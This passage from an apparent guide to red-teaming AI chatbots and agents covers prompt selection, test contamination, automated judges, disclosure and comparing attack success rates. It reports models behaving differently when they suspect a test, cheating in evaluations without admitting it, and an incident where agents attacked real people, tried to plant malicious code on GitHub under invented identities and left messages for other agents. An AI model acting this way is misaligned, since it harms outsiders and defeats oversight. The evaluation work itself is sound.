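| All succeed 10% of the time | about 100 | 10% |
| 900 succeed 2% of the time, 100 succeed 50% of the time | about 68 | 37% |
| 900 never succeed, 100 always succeed | 100 | 100% |

In all three cases, the testers kept only prompts that had worked on the first run, so they need a second run to find out how good the set is. They should use the first run to choose prompts and publish only the success rate from the second. Rerunning 100 prompts takes little effort compared with trying 1,000.

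Rerunning the prompts does not make the set fair for comparing systems. Suppose that, out of 1,000 possible prompts, each of two chatbots always fails on 100, and that one chatbot's failures are unrelated to the other's. If testers build their set from the 100 prompts that succeed against the first chatbot, it will fail on all 100 every time, while the second will fail on about ten. The first will look ten times worse even though the two are equally weak.

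Selecting the best replies causes a similar problem. *Comparison requires valid measurement* examines two attacks with reported success rates of 89 and 31 per cent. For the first attack, the researchers sampled eight replies to each prompt under each of several settings and then judged the top reply, so some of its advantage may have come from having more chances. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own experiments, where the model that judged the final results had also helped some attacks generate prompts or guide their search. Using the same model in both roles may produce attacks that are tailored to its judgements.

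### Prompts that the developer has already seen

Once a prompt is public, developers can train their models to refuse it, either deliberately or because it turns up in the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) looked for signs of this in guardrail models, which screen text and block harmful requests. The researchers compared accuracy on 1,300 published prompts with accuracy on 145 they wrote themselves. Every model was less accurate on the new prompts. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B, which was the most accurate model overall, was 57.2 percentage points lower on them.

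With 145 new prompts, sampling error would rarely exceed about eight points, so chance cannot explain a gap of that size. Familiarity may explain only part of it. The published prompts asked for harmful things openly, while the new ones placed the request in a context that the filter had to understand, so they would have been harder to catch even for a filter that had seen neither kind. A cleaner comparison would use new prompts in the same style as the old ones. Kaur recommends reporting the gap in success rates between known and new attacks alongside the usual result.

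A developer that receives the actual test set in advance can prepare for it even more easily. Suppose the railway's supplier asks for the prompts two weeks ahead so that its security staff will not mistake the exercise for a real attack. Its engineers try the prompts, find that the chatbot reveals the code, and block those prompts. They have done nothing dishonest, but a clean result now shows only that the chatbot withholds the code when given the prompts on the list.

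The organisers can usually meet the supplier's need by sharing the dates, the test accounts and the kinds of harm to be tested, but not the wording of the prompts. If the contract requires them to disclose prompts, they can write twice as many as they need and disclose a random half. If attacks succeeded much more often with the undisclosed prompts, that would be strong evidence that the supplier had prepared for the disclosed ones.

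### Prompts unlike real use

Kaur measured how closely two popular public prompt sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble what people type into chatbots. The comparison used 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and two measures of similarity. The first, TF-IDF, is based on the words that texts share and gives more weight to unusual words. The second uses a neural network to turn each text into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

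| Average similarity | By shared words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark prompts with one another | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts with real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

A higher figure means the texts are more alike. By either method, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Two other measures, which compare whole collections instead of pairs of texts, also separated the benchmarks from the real queries. On those measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so agreement between them would not show that either represents real use.

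Some separation is expected because a collection of harmful requests should look different from everyday questions. Kaur notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M samples ordinary use, but a public chatbot also receives deliberate attacks. A benchmark could be very unlike ordinary use and still closely resemble those attacks, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. The comparison is therefore a good reason not to treat a failure rate on AdvBench as the rate ordinary users would experience, but it does not show whether AdvBench is a good sample of what attackers try.

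Unrealistic prompts can make a system look less safe than it is in real use, so organisers cannot assume that they only make it look safer because the model notices the test and behaves well. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The models were working as agents on long tasks and had to respond to warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was wrong. The study did not cover attacks on chatbots, so the size of the gap may not carry over to them.

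### How public test programmes choose prompts

Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. It collects attacks from public competitions, in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the results for each model. In November 2026, a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7 per cent chance of breaking those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9 and 6.2 per cent.

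Hiding the items prevents developers from training on them directly, but outsiders then have to trust Gray Swan's choice of items. The competitions began in September 2024, so some of the attacks may be much older than the models they now test.

The competitions show what people achieve when they can adapt their attacks. In the competition held from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times (2.8 per cent of messages). The rate ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average and presumably learned as they went, so the messages are not independent trials. About a quarter of the participants broke a model at least once.

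Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched a Safety Index on 1 December 2026. According to the firm's *Toward a safer future* (2026), the index combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own, which tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. It includes harmful and harmless requests about the same types of harm, because a model that refused everything would otherwise get the top score. Refusing harmful requests counts more toward the final score than answering harmless ones.

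The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This makes the scoring more reliable, but a good score doesn't show whether a chatbot will leak a discount code. Reusing public evaluations makes the index easier to understand and check, but some models may have already trained on the prompts.

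*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, with more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. For its jailbreak tests, MLCommons runs each prompt first in plain form and then in an altered, adversarial form. It calls the fall in the share of acceptable answers the Resilience Gap. Comparing the two results separates the effect of the attack from the difficulty of the request. But a model that answers harmful requests even in plain form can have a small gap, so readers need both rates as well as the gap.

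### Remedies and their costs

Testers can keep some prompts unpublished, but the company under test still receives every prompt and can log it. A private set is therefore most valuable the first time testers use it. Privacy also makes the results harder to check. Kaur suggests that independent bodies maintain such sets and control access, which would let someone other than the organisers inspect the prompts. A small institution can do something similar by depositing its set with a university before the exercise starts.

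Writing each request in several ways reduces the influence of any one wording, which Angell and colleagues found can be very large. It also reduces the number of different requests the organisers can test. With time for 120 prompts, they can test 120 requests in one wording each or 40 in three. If they choose the second plan, they should report how many of the 40 requests produced a failure in at least one wording, as well as the total number of failures.

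Harmless control requests show whether a product is safe or merely unhelpful. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* advises counting needless refusals as failures alongside harmful answers. For the railway, a control might be an employee's question about how to apply for the staff discount. If the chatbot refuses that too, its refusal to reveal the code is weaker evidence that it is safe. Controls can also expose technical faults, such as a test account that gets an error message whatever the tester types.

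*FORTRESS* (2025), a set of prompts about national security and public safety, pairs every harmful prompt with a harmless version to test whether models refuse needlessly. Models of that time differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14 out of 100 for risk but 22 for needless refusal, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 78 for risk and almost zero for needless refusal. Risk scores alone would have hidden this trade-off. Scale Labs, which publishes the current FORTRESS results, uses both public and private prompts.

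Writing one control per harmful request doubles the number of attempts, and writing a good one takes skill. Harmless prompts that sound dangerous also stop being informative once developers have dealt with them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page marks that set, which has 450 prompts including both harmless ones and their unsafe lookalikes, as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates models well. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) recommends writing one topic in four ways and checking that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. This suits cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask for the same tools.

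In September 2026, their employer, Scale AI, ran 1,849 human-written prompts about cyber misuse against six models. The worst, an open-weight model that anyone can download, gave harmful answers to 44 per cent of them. The closed models from leading developers all stayed below 16 per cent, and the two best stayed below 1 per cent. Each prompt was a single message, so the results do not show how the models would respond in a longer conversation.

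Sampling from real logs is the most direct way to make prompts realistic, but outsiders seldom have access, and somebody has to remove personal information. Harmful requests may also be rare. If they make up one in a thousand conversations, the organisers need about 100,000 conversations to find 100. Logs are therefore better for writing harmless controls and learning how customers phrase things than for collecting attacks. Testers without access to logs can look at public forums. One interviewee in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* did this after noticing users discussing how to "tame" a social chatbot.

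Writers who have not seen the system cannot tailor prompts to its weaknesses, which makes comparisons fairer. For one evaluation, Scale AI had its red-teamers write 91.5 per cent of the prompts from scratch without targeting any particular model. A different person, who had seen no model's responses, then chose which prompts to keep. But prompts written this way miss weaknesses peculiar to one product, such as a booking form that lets a passenger insert hidden instructions, so live probing is needed to find them.

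### Combining the two in a short exercise

A beginner's guide in the publication Indicator, from the founder of a red team at Google, suggests an order that works well in a short exercise. The testers first define the harms, invent user personas and write a library of prompts. They then explore freely, sort the successful attacks into types of failure and finish with an attack based on what they have learned.

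The railway could adapt this for four testers over two eight-hour days. Beforehand, people who have not used the chatbot write 60 requests for protected information, in two wordings each, and 60 harmless controls. Running these 180 prompts three times each takes 540 conversations, which at a minute each is nine hours of work, or a little over two hours when split among the four testers. If the testers spend the last two hours of the second day measuring what they have found, about 47 of their 64 working hours remain for live probing.

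The written set does not always need to be this long. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the answers of 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's full score if a program chose each question based on the model's earlier answers, as in some computerised exams. This cut the cost of testing by 97 to 99 per cent. But the method works only for benchmarks that many models have already taken, so an institution cannot use it with a new list of prompts. The short version also measures the same thing as the full benchmark, with the same biases.

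During live probing, the testers should add new prompts to a separate list and leave the written set unchanged. Otherwise the set will fill with prompts that worked on this chatbot, and the success rate will no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

Suppose a tester discovers on the second morning that the chatbot reveals the code when a passenger asks for help with a certain kind of form. To estimate how reliable the technique is, the tester writes 20 new requests that use it, before trying any of them, and runs each in a fresh conversation. If six produce the real code, the success rate for these requests is 30 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 12 to 54 per cent. The rate excludes the conversation in which the tester discovered the technique, since that conversation is on record only because the technique worked.

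When an exercise covers several products, testers can save time by starting with the one that seems hardest to break. NIST reports that, in the competition CAISI analysed, attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. Testers can then replay a successful attack on the other products within minutes. Replays help find failures, but testers need the written set to rank the products, because an attack built for one product tends to make that product look worse than the rest.

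## Running the sessions, scoring the outputs and reporting

Once the organisers have chosen the systems, harms and prompts, they need a procedure that runs from written permission to a published report. Mistakes in this procedure can spoil a well-designed exercise. A judge that wrongly flags only 2 per cent of harmless outputs can produce a list of mostly false failures, and testers who give an AI agent internet access can end up attacking people outside the test.

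### The OWASP manual

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (October 2026) describes one current procedure, which has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the attack surface (every point where an attacker could reach the system), exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. The manual covers models, applications, AI agents and interfaces that handle more than text.

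Planning, exploitation, impact assessment and reporting suit an exercise of any length. In a two-day test of a chat window, testers can limit reconnaissance and mapping to an hour of listing the product's features, account types and connected services. Persistence, which in security testing means keeping access after the first break-in, matters only if the product remembers earlier conversations or can act on its own. Remediation is the developer's job, and an outside institution can do little more than schedule a retest.

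All eight phases make sense for an agent that can read a company's email and change its records, but for the railway's chatbot they would use up much of the two days before anyone attacked it. OWASP also emphasises integration with defensive operations, which covert auditors cannot attempt without revealing themselves. The eight phases do not include a separate one for scoring, which a chatbot exercise needs because it is often hard to tell whether an output is a failure.

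### Scope, permission and accounts

The organisers should write down the threat model, the systems, harms and languages to test, the kinds of attack they allow, the stopping time and the success criteria. The criteria should settle borderline cases in advance. For the railway, the real discount code on the screen is a failure and an invented code is not, but the organisers also need to decide whether half of the real code counts. If they decide this after seeing the outputs, they may choose the answer that suits them. The document should also name someone who can stop the exercise, and include instructions for testers who come across something outside the scope, such as another passenger's booking.

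Permission should specify the dates, accounts and methods, grant the right to publish, and include a promise not to take legal action against testers who keep to the agreement. The railway can authorise attacks on its own software, but its chatbot may run on another company's model and a third company's servers, and their terms may forbid such tests. A lawyer should check all of these terms. Covert auditors have no permission to rely on, so they need to know that their own legal powers are sufficient. No company can authorise material that is illegal to create or possess, such as sexual images of children, so organisers should leave those tests to bodies with specific legal authority.

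A new test account has no saved memories or past warnings, whereas a real customer may have used the product for a year. This could make misuse harder from a new account, if the company watches new accounts more closely, or easier, if the company needs a long history to recognise a pattern of misuse. If there is time, the organisers should open some accounts weeks ahead and use them normally. They should also switch off any memory feature between attempts that they want to count as independent. If the company suspends an account during the test, the organisers should report it as a result, because suspension is one of the product's safeguards.

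The report should name the type of access in the same sentence as the result, because a bare model and the finished product can fail in different ways.

### Logging, sessions and reruns

For every conversation, the testers should record the product and version, the date and time, the account, the language, the settings and the full text, including refusals. Consumer apps often don't display an exact version, but a precise time may let the developer look it up. The logs will contain whatever harmful material the testers obtain, so only a few people should have access to them.

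One person should coordinate the sessions instead of attacking. The coordinator checks that the testers cover the agreed scope, makes sure they take breaks, and keeps them from exchanging ideas if the organisers want to count each tester's campaign separately. Each tester should write a line or two every half hour about what they are trying, because readers can rarely tell from a log of prompts why someone abandoned an approach.

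When a tester finds a failure, a second tester should rerun it the same day from another account, since the company may change the product overnight. The organisers should set the number of reruns beforehand, because testers otherwise tend to stop as soon as one reproduces the failure. Ten is a reasonable number, but a technique that succeeds one time in five will still fail in all ten reruns about 11 per cent of the time. The report should therefore list a failure that nobody can repeat as "seen once", provided the log shows that it was real.

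### When the model suspects a test

Even with realistic accounts and settings, a model may behave differently from how it normally would if it works out that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether a model behaves as intended) in 96 per cent of cases. The model may not have believed this each time it considered it, and the figure does not measure how much its behaviour changed.

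Suppose the railway's chatbot from the earlier example suspected a test in 96 per cent of the 320 clean conversations and always protected the code when it did. Only about 13 conversations would then be evidence of how it treats passengers, and the upper bound on the leak rate would rise from 0.93 to about 21 per cent. If suspicion made no difference, the bound would stay at 0.93 per cent. The organisers cannot tell from the clean result alone which case they are in.

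There is little evidence on the size of the effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, in an environment built to tempt agents into taking a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent), which fits Hsu and Arnesen's earlier finding that telling agents about an evaluation had no significant effect. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result is right, a test that the model recognises could easily miss a common fault, because ten clean runs in a row would occur less than 2 per cent of the time at the 34 per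 cent rate but 48 per cent of the time at the 7 per cent rate.

Developers have better tools for studying how awareness of a test changes a model's behaviour, but they have published few answers. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the document that Anthropic released with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged from readings of the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. According to cheema, the document offers little or no estimate of how large the changes in behaviour were, or whether they were for the better. Choosing a product built on another country's model is unlikely to avoid the problem for long. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no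 evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within months.

How much this matters also depends on what gives the test away. If the wording of a jailbreak attempt triggers the refusal, a real attacker who sends the same words will probably be refused too, so the clean result carries over to real attacks. That is not the case if the refusal depends on a clue found only in tests, such as an account called "redteam04" or a customer record with an obviously invented address. Models can be good at finding such clues. In April 2026, AISI described an agent that identified the institute by name from inside an isolated test environment, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research.

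The organisers should therefore remove such clues and log every reply that mentions a test. They can also run part of the written set twice, once unchanged and once with an opening statement that this is a test. If the failure rates differ, the model's behaviour depends on whether it treats the session as a test, and the clean result deserves less weight. Equal rates are only mildly reassuring, because the model may have treated both runs as tests.

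### Testing agents with live access

A model may also behave worse than usual if it treats everything around it as fake. This matters most in tests of agents, which use tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened when the institute gave agents access to the open internet that July.

The agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. AISI ran the task 122 times with seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions in total against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case,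 Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used invented identities to press a volunteer to approve it.

The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. But the unauthorised actions had begun on 25 July, and the security team noticed them only on 28 July, when its general monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped every run within an hour.

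AISI identified several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary. There had also been a warning in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which appeared four days before the first unauthorised action. It describes an earlier task that was impossible because of a setup mistake, where the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. In both cases, a persistent agent had an open connection and a faulty task that seemed to leave no legitimate way to succeed.

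The open connection also damaged the experiment, because some runs were no longer independent trials. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can flag or block an action during a run, and a review of how it designs evaluations, including checks that each task can be solved by the intended route. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that the changes were in place and that most evaluations could resume. However, monitoring may become less dependable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving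 agent are weakening.

Organisers also need to check that a closed environment is in fact closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. A small institution can at least try to open an outside website from the test machine before the first session and again each morning.

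Closing the environment can make the test understate the danger, because an agent that cannot download tools may fail at something a real attacker's agent would manage. Invented websites and colleagues may also make the model more suspicious. But a simulation can still expose serious faults. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July task in a simulation, and Mythos 5 again attacked frequently. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

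A compromise is to allow access to a short list of outside sites and provide local copies of common software, along with mailboxes and web pages that the organisers own. Outsiders testing a deployed agent cannot close off its environment, so they should give it only accounts and recipients that belong to the exercise, keep real payment details away from it, and have each run watched by someone who can stop it at once.

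### Scoring the outputs

Suppose the testers collect 1,000 outputs, of which five are truly harmful. An automated judge catches 90 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. On average it will mark them like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Harmless | 19.9 | 975.1 | 995 |
| Total | 24.4 | 975.6 | 1,000 |

The judge flags about 24 outputs as failures, but fewer than one in five of them is a real failure. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 199 to one, so even a false-flag rate of 2 per cent produces more false flags than correct ones.

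The error also hides improvement. If the developer fixes the problem completely, the judge will still flag about 20 of the next 1,000 outputs, so the reported rate will fall only from 2.4 to 2.0 per cent.

In principle, the organisers can correct the reported rate by subtracting the false-flag rate and dividing the result by the difference between the catch rate and the false-flag rate. Here that gives (2.44 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 0.5 per cent, which is the true rate. But if they wrongly believe that the judge flags 2.4 per cent of harmless outputs, the same formula gives about 0.05 per cent, a tenth of the true rate. When failures are rare, it is much safer for a person to read all 24 flagged outputs, which takes an hour or two.

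To estimate how many failures the judge misses, testers can give it outputs that they already know to be harmful and count how many it catches. Reading the flagged outputs does not reveal the missed failures, and a random sample of the unflagged ones won't help much, because those 976 outputs contain only 0.5 harmful ones on average. Twenty known examples give only a rough estimate. If the judge catches 18 of them, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 68 to 99 per cent. AISI did something similar with a program that looks for cheating by agents. It revised the program several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples that people had identified. AISI still treats the program's counts as minimums.

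Asking the tested model whether it misbehaved is not a reliable check. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

### Double scoring and expert checks

People make scoring errors too, so two of them should mark each flagged output without seeing each other's marks or knowing which product it came from. A third person settles any disagreements. If the same people keep disagreeing about the same kind of output, the success criteria are probably unclear and need reviewing before scoring continues.

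Percentage agreement between scorers is misleading when failures are rare. Suppose two judges have the error rates in the table and err independently. They will agree on 96 per cent of the 1,000 outputs, almost entirely because both pass the harmless ones. Of the 24 outputs that one judge flags, the other will flag only four or five. Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, is only about 0.16. The organisers should therefore report how often the second scorer confirmed a failure that the first had flagged.

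Counting only the outputs that both judges flag would produce a list in which about 91 per cent are real failures, but would miss about one real failure in five. This works only if the judges' errors are independent. Two automated judges built on the same model may make the same mistakes, in which case the second adds very little.

Scorers should also judge separately whether the safeguards failed and whether the output would work. Someone can check the discount code by entering it in a test booking. A specialist should judge dangerous technical advice by reading it, without trying it out, and should compare it with what an ordinary web search would provide. The US Government Accountability Office also used expert verification in its test of four chatbots. Advice that would not work still counts as a safeguard failure, because the product did not refuse, but it is weaker evidence of danger.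 The specialist should record only a verdict and a short reason, since a list of the errors could help someone correct the advice.

### Severity and private disclosure

A severity rating helps the developer decide what to fix first. A small institution can rate each confirmed failure on how much harm the output could do, how much skill an attacker would need to get it, and how many people could reach it. It should report frequency separately instead of multiplying everything into one score. Otherwise a rude reply that appears every day may get the same score as lethal medical advice that appears once in a thousand conversations.

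The organisers should tell the developer about a failure privately, once a person has confirmed it and a second tester has tried the reruns. The message should include the exact inputs and outputs, the times and accounts, the number of successful reruns and the planned publication date. Telling the developer reveals a covert audit, so the auditors may want to finish their sessions first, but they should not wait if the failure could seriously hurt someone in the meantime.

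Computer security has long-standing conventions for disclosing flaws, and in 2025 AISI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how to adapt them to AI safeguards. The conventions don't fit AI safeguards perfectly. A software patch can permanently fix a particular flaw, but a filter that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may miss the next, so a retest should include new wordings. The same jailbreak may also work on several companies' products, so the organisers may have to notify more than one developer.

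Other people may also need to be told. Before publishing its account of the July incident, AISI notified GitHub, worked with it to remove what the agent had left behind and inform the users the agent had contacted, and got in touch with other affected parties.

Majumdar and colleagues recommend tracking each finding until the developer has fixed it and someone has verified that the fix causes no new problems. Without this tracking, they write, red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise". A careless fix to the railway's chatbot, for example, might stop it from telling employees how to apply for the discount.

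### The public report

The public report should describe attacks by type and leave out any working bypass. It should also give enough numbers for readers to weigh the result, which even large companies seldom do. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of failures and trials. None of the documents reported how far the trials depended on one another.

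Kaur proposes a 22-line template, to be filled in once for each model and kind of harm. Several lines require statistical help or data about real traffic that a small institution will not have. The table below keeps the 12 most practical lines, uses the type of procedure as the column headings, and adds lines for the version tested, the testers' access and signs of evaluation awareness. The entries are invented and describe a clean two-day test of the railway's chatbot, in which four testers worked separately using the written set of 60 requests from the previous section.

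| Line | Written set | Live probing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm and threat model | Leak of staff discount code to a passenger with no technical skills | Same |
| Version and dates | Passenger app 4.2, 9–10 November 2026 | Same |
| Access | Full product, new free accounts, memory off | Full product, two new and two year-old accounts |
| Trial unit | One conversation | One tester's whole campaign, about 8 hours |
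| Trials | 360 | 4 |
| Failures | 0 | 0 |
| Runs per prompt | 3 of each wording, 6 of each request | Does not apply |
| Correlation within a request | 0.26, assumed | Does not apply |
| 95% upper bound | 0.83% of conversations | 53% of campaigns |
| Upper bound allowing for correlation | About 1.4% of conversations | Does not apply |
| Success against a weakened copy | 41 of 360 conversations | 2 of 2 campaigns |
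| Success against acceptable systems | Not measured | Not measured |
| Signs that the model suspected a test | 3 replies mentioned testing; reasoning not visible | None seen; reasoning not visible |
| Claim | Requests like these get the code in at most about 1.4% of conversations | A similar tester with 8 hours could still succeed up to about half the time |

The two columns need separate claims because their trials differ in kind. Combining them as "364 clean trials" would hide how little evidence the exercise gives about a determined attacker. The weakened copy is the positive control, and its line shows that both methods could find at least one known leak. Readers cannot use Kaur's formula to convert the clean campaigns into a change in the odds without the success rate against acceptable systems. "Not measured" is still a useful entry because it stops readers from assuming that somebody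 checked.

The claims also rest on the assumption that the model behaved the same way with the testers as it does with passengers. The organisers should state that assumption next to the claims whenever they quote them, including in the press release.

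## Repeating the exercise and comparing results over time

A red-team result describes one version of a product, attacked with the methods the testers knew at the time. It becomes less reliable as the product, the attacks and the users change, so an institution that wants to know how safe a chatbot is a year later has to test it again. Comparing the two rounds is harder, because the attack success rate can fall even if the chatbot is no harder to break.

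### Why a result expires

Suppliers often change a product without telling anyone. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, list changes to the model, such as further training or compression, and changes around it, such as new standing instructions, filters or tools. They checked the public documents of nine companies that offer models through an API. Eight published release notes, but only two flagged changes relevant to safety. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one in the company's safety report. Seven also ran a consumer chatbot, and none disclosed exactly which model version the chatbot was using.

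Testers also can't tell from a product's name whether the model has changed. DeepSeek kept the API name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases in nineteen months while the model behind it changed.

Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) over more than four months. Each check recorded the probabilities the model gave to a single piece of text. The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, about 15 per cent of the total. Two hosting companies declined to give details when asked about the changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a way to make such monitoring cheap enough for wide use. Consumer apps don't display the probabilities, so testers who have only the chat window need a cruder check, such as sending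 the same prompts every week.

Results also go out of date for reasons other than updates. Someone may publish a new jailbreak that people who could never have invented it can copy. The supplier may block only the prompts in the last report, or the users may change. Suppose the railway's old prompts and its testers' newly devised attacks each succeeded 10 per cent of the time in the last round. The table uses invented numbers to show how each change would appear in the next round.

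| What changed since the last round | Old prompts | Newly devised attacks | Leaks to real passengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier loosened a filter | 20% | 20% | More |
| A new jailbreak spread online | 10% | 25% | More |
| The supplier blocked only the old prompts | 1% | 10% | About the same |
| More passengers write in French, where the chatbot is weaker | 10% | 10% | More |

If the railway reran only its old prompts, it would notice the loosened filter but miss the new jailbreak and the French-speaking passengers. It would also mistake the blocked prompts for a real improvement.

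### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement*, by Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, explains when two attack success rates can be compared. They treat a rate as an estimate, just as a survival rate in a medical trial is used to estimate how future patients will do. Two-year survival on a new drug can't fairly be compared with three-year survival on an old one, but red-teamers often make similar comparisons.

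The rate is an estimate of an attack success probability, and testers need a threat model to define that probability. Chouldechova and colleagues divide the threat model into three parts:

- The success criteria, *s*, determine which replies truly count as failures. A judge only approximates them.
- The goal distribution, *D*, is the range of harmful requests that matter, with the weight that each should have. A prompt set is a sample from it.
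- The conditions, *C*, cover how the attacks take place, including the testers' access, knowledge and resources.

The attack success probability is then

α = P(the reply to a request drawn from *D*, under conditions *C*, meets *s*)

and two rates are comparable if they meet two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the probabilities behind them are worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate is an accurate estimate of its own probability. More trials do not help with either, because they only give a more precise estimate of the wrong thing.

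The comparison described earlier, between attacks with success rates of 89 and 31 per cent, does not meet the first requirement because the researchers sampled 392 replies to each request for the first attack and only one for the second.

Poorly chosen requests can make a success rate invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used to test whether models break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They judged that complying would clearly break the rules in one case, might break them in seven, and would not in two, so a high success rate on this list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

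The judge can also make a rate invalid, even if it is equally accurate in both rounds. In one of their examples, two systems both fail half the time and the judge classifies 80 per cent of each system's outputs correctly, yet the reported rates are 60 and 46 per cent. The judge catches 90 per cent of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30 per cent of its harmless replies, but for the second system it catches 76 per cent and wrongly flags 16 per cent. A model update can shift the judge's error rates in this way by changing how the chatbot words its refusals. In one study they cite, the judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, but rarely made this error with other models.

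Running the same test twice does not guarantee a fair comparison. The supplier may have trained the new version on the test prompts, for instance. Different tests can also be fairly compared. To compare toxic language in English and French, testers need one definition of toxicity but different prompts.

A team needs the framework only to compare numbers, because a single reproduced failure is enough to prove that the system can fail. The goal distribution is the hardest part for a small institution, because nobody knows everything attackers will ask for. The practical solution is to use a written list of requests and limit the claim to requests like those.

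### The experiment on 100 requests

To show how much the conditions matter, Chouldechova and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to two of Meta's Llama 2 chat models. They used 49 combinations of settings that control how randomly a model chooses its words, and collected 49 replies to each request under each combination, for a total of 240,100 replies per model.

When they scored each of these replies separately, the success rate against the larger model stayed at about 20 per cent, except at the highest temperatures (the most random settings). When they counted a request as broken if any of its 49 replies succeeded, the rate rose steadily with temperature.

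The two scores diverge because randomness spreads the successes over more requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the success rate is 20 per cent, however many replies the testers collect. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, the rate for single replies is still 20 per cent, but almost every request will succeed at least once in 49 replies. In the experiment, higher temperatures reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly more, which made a large difference over 49 tries.

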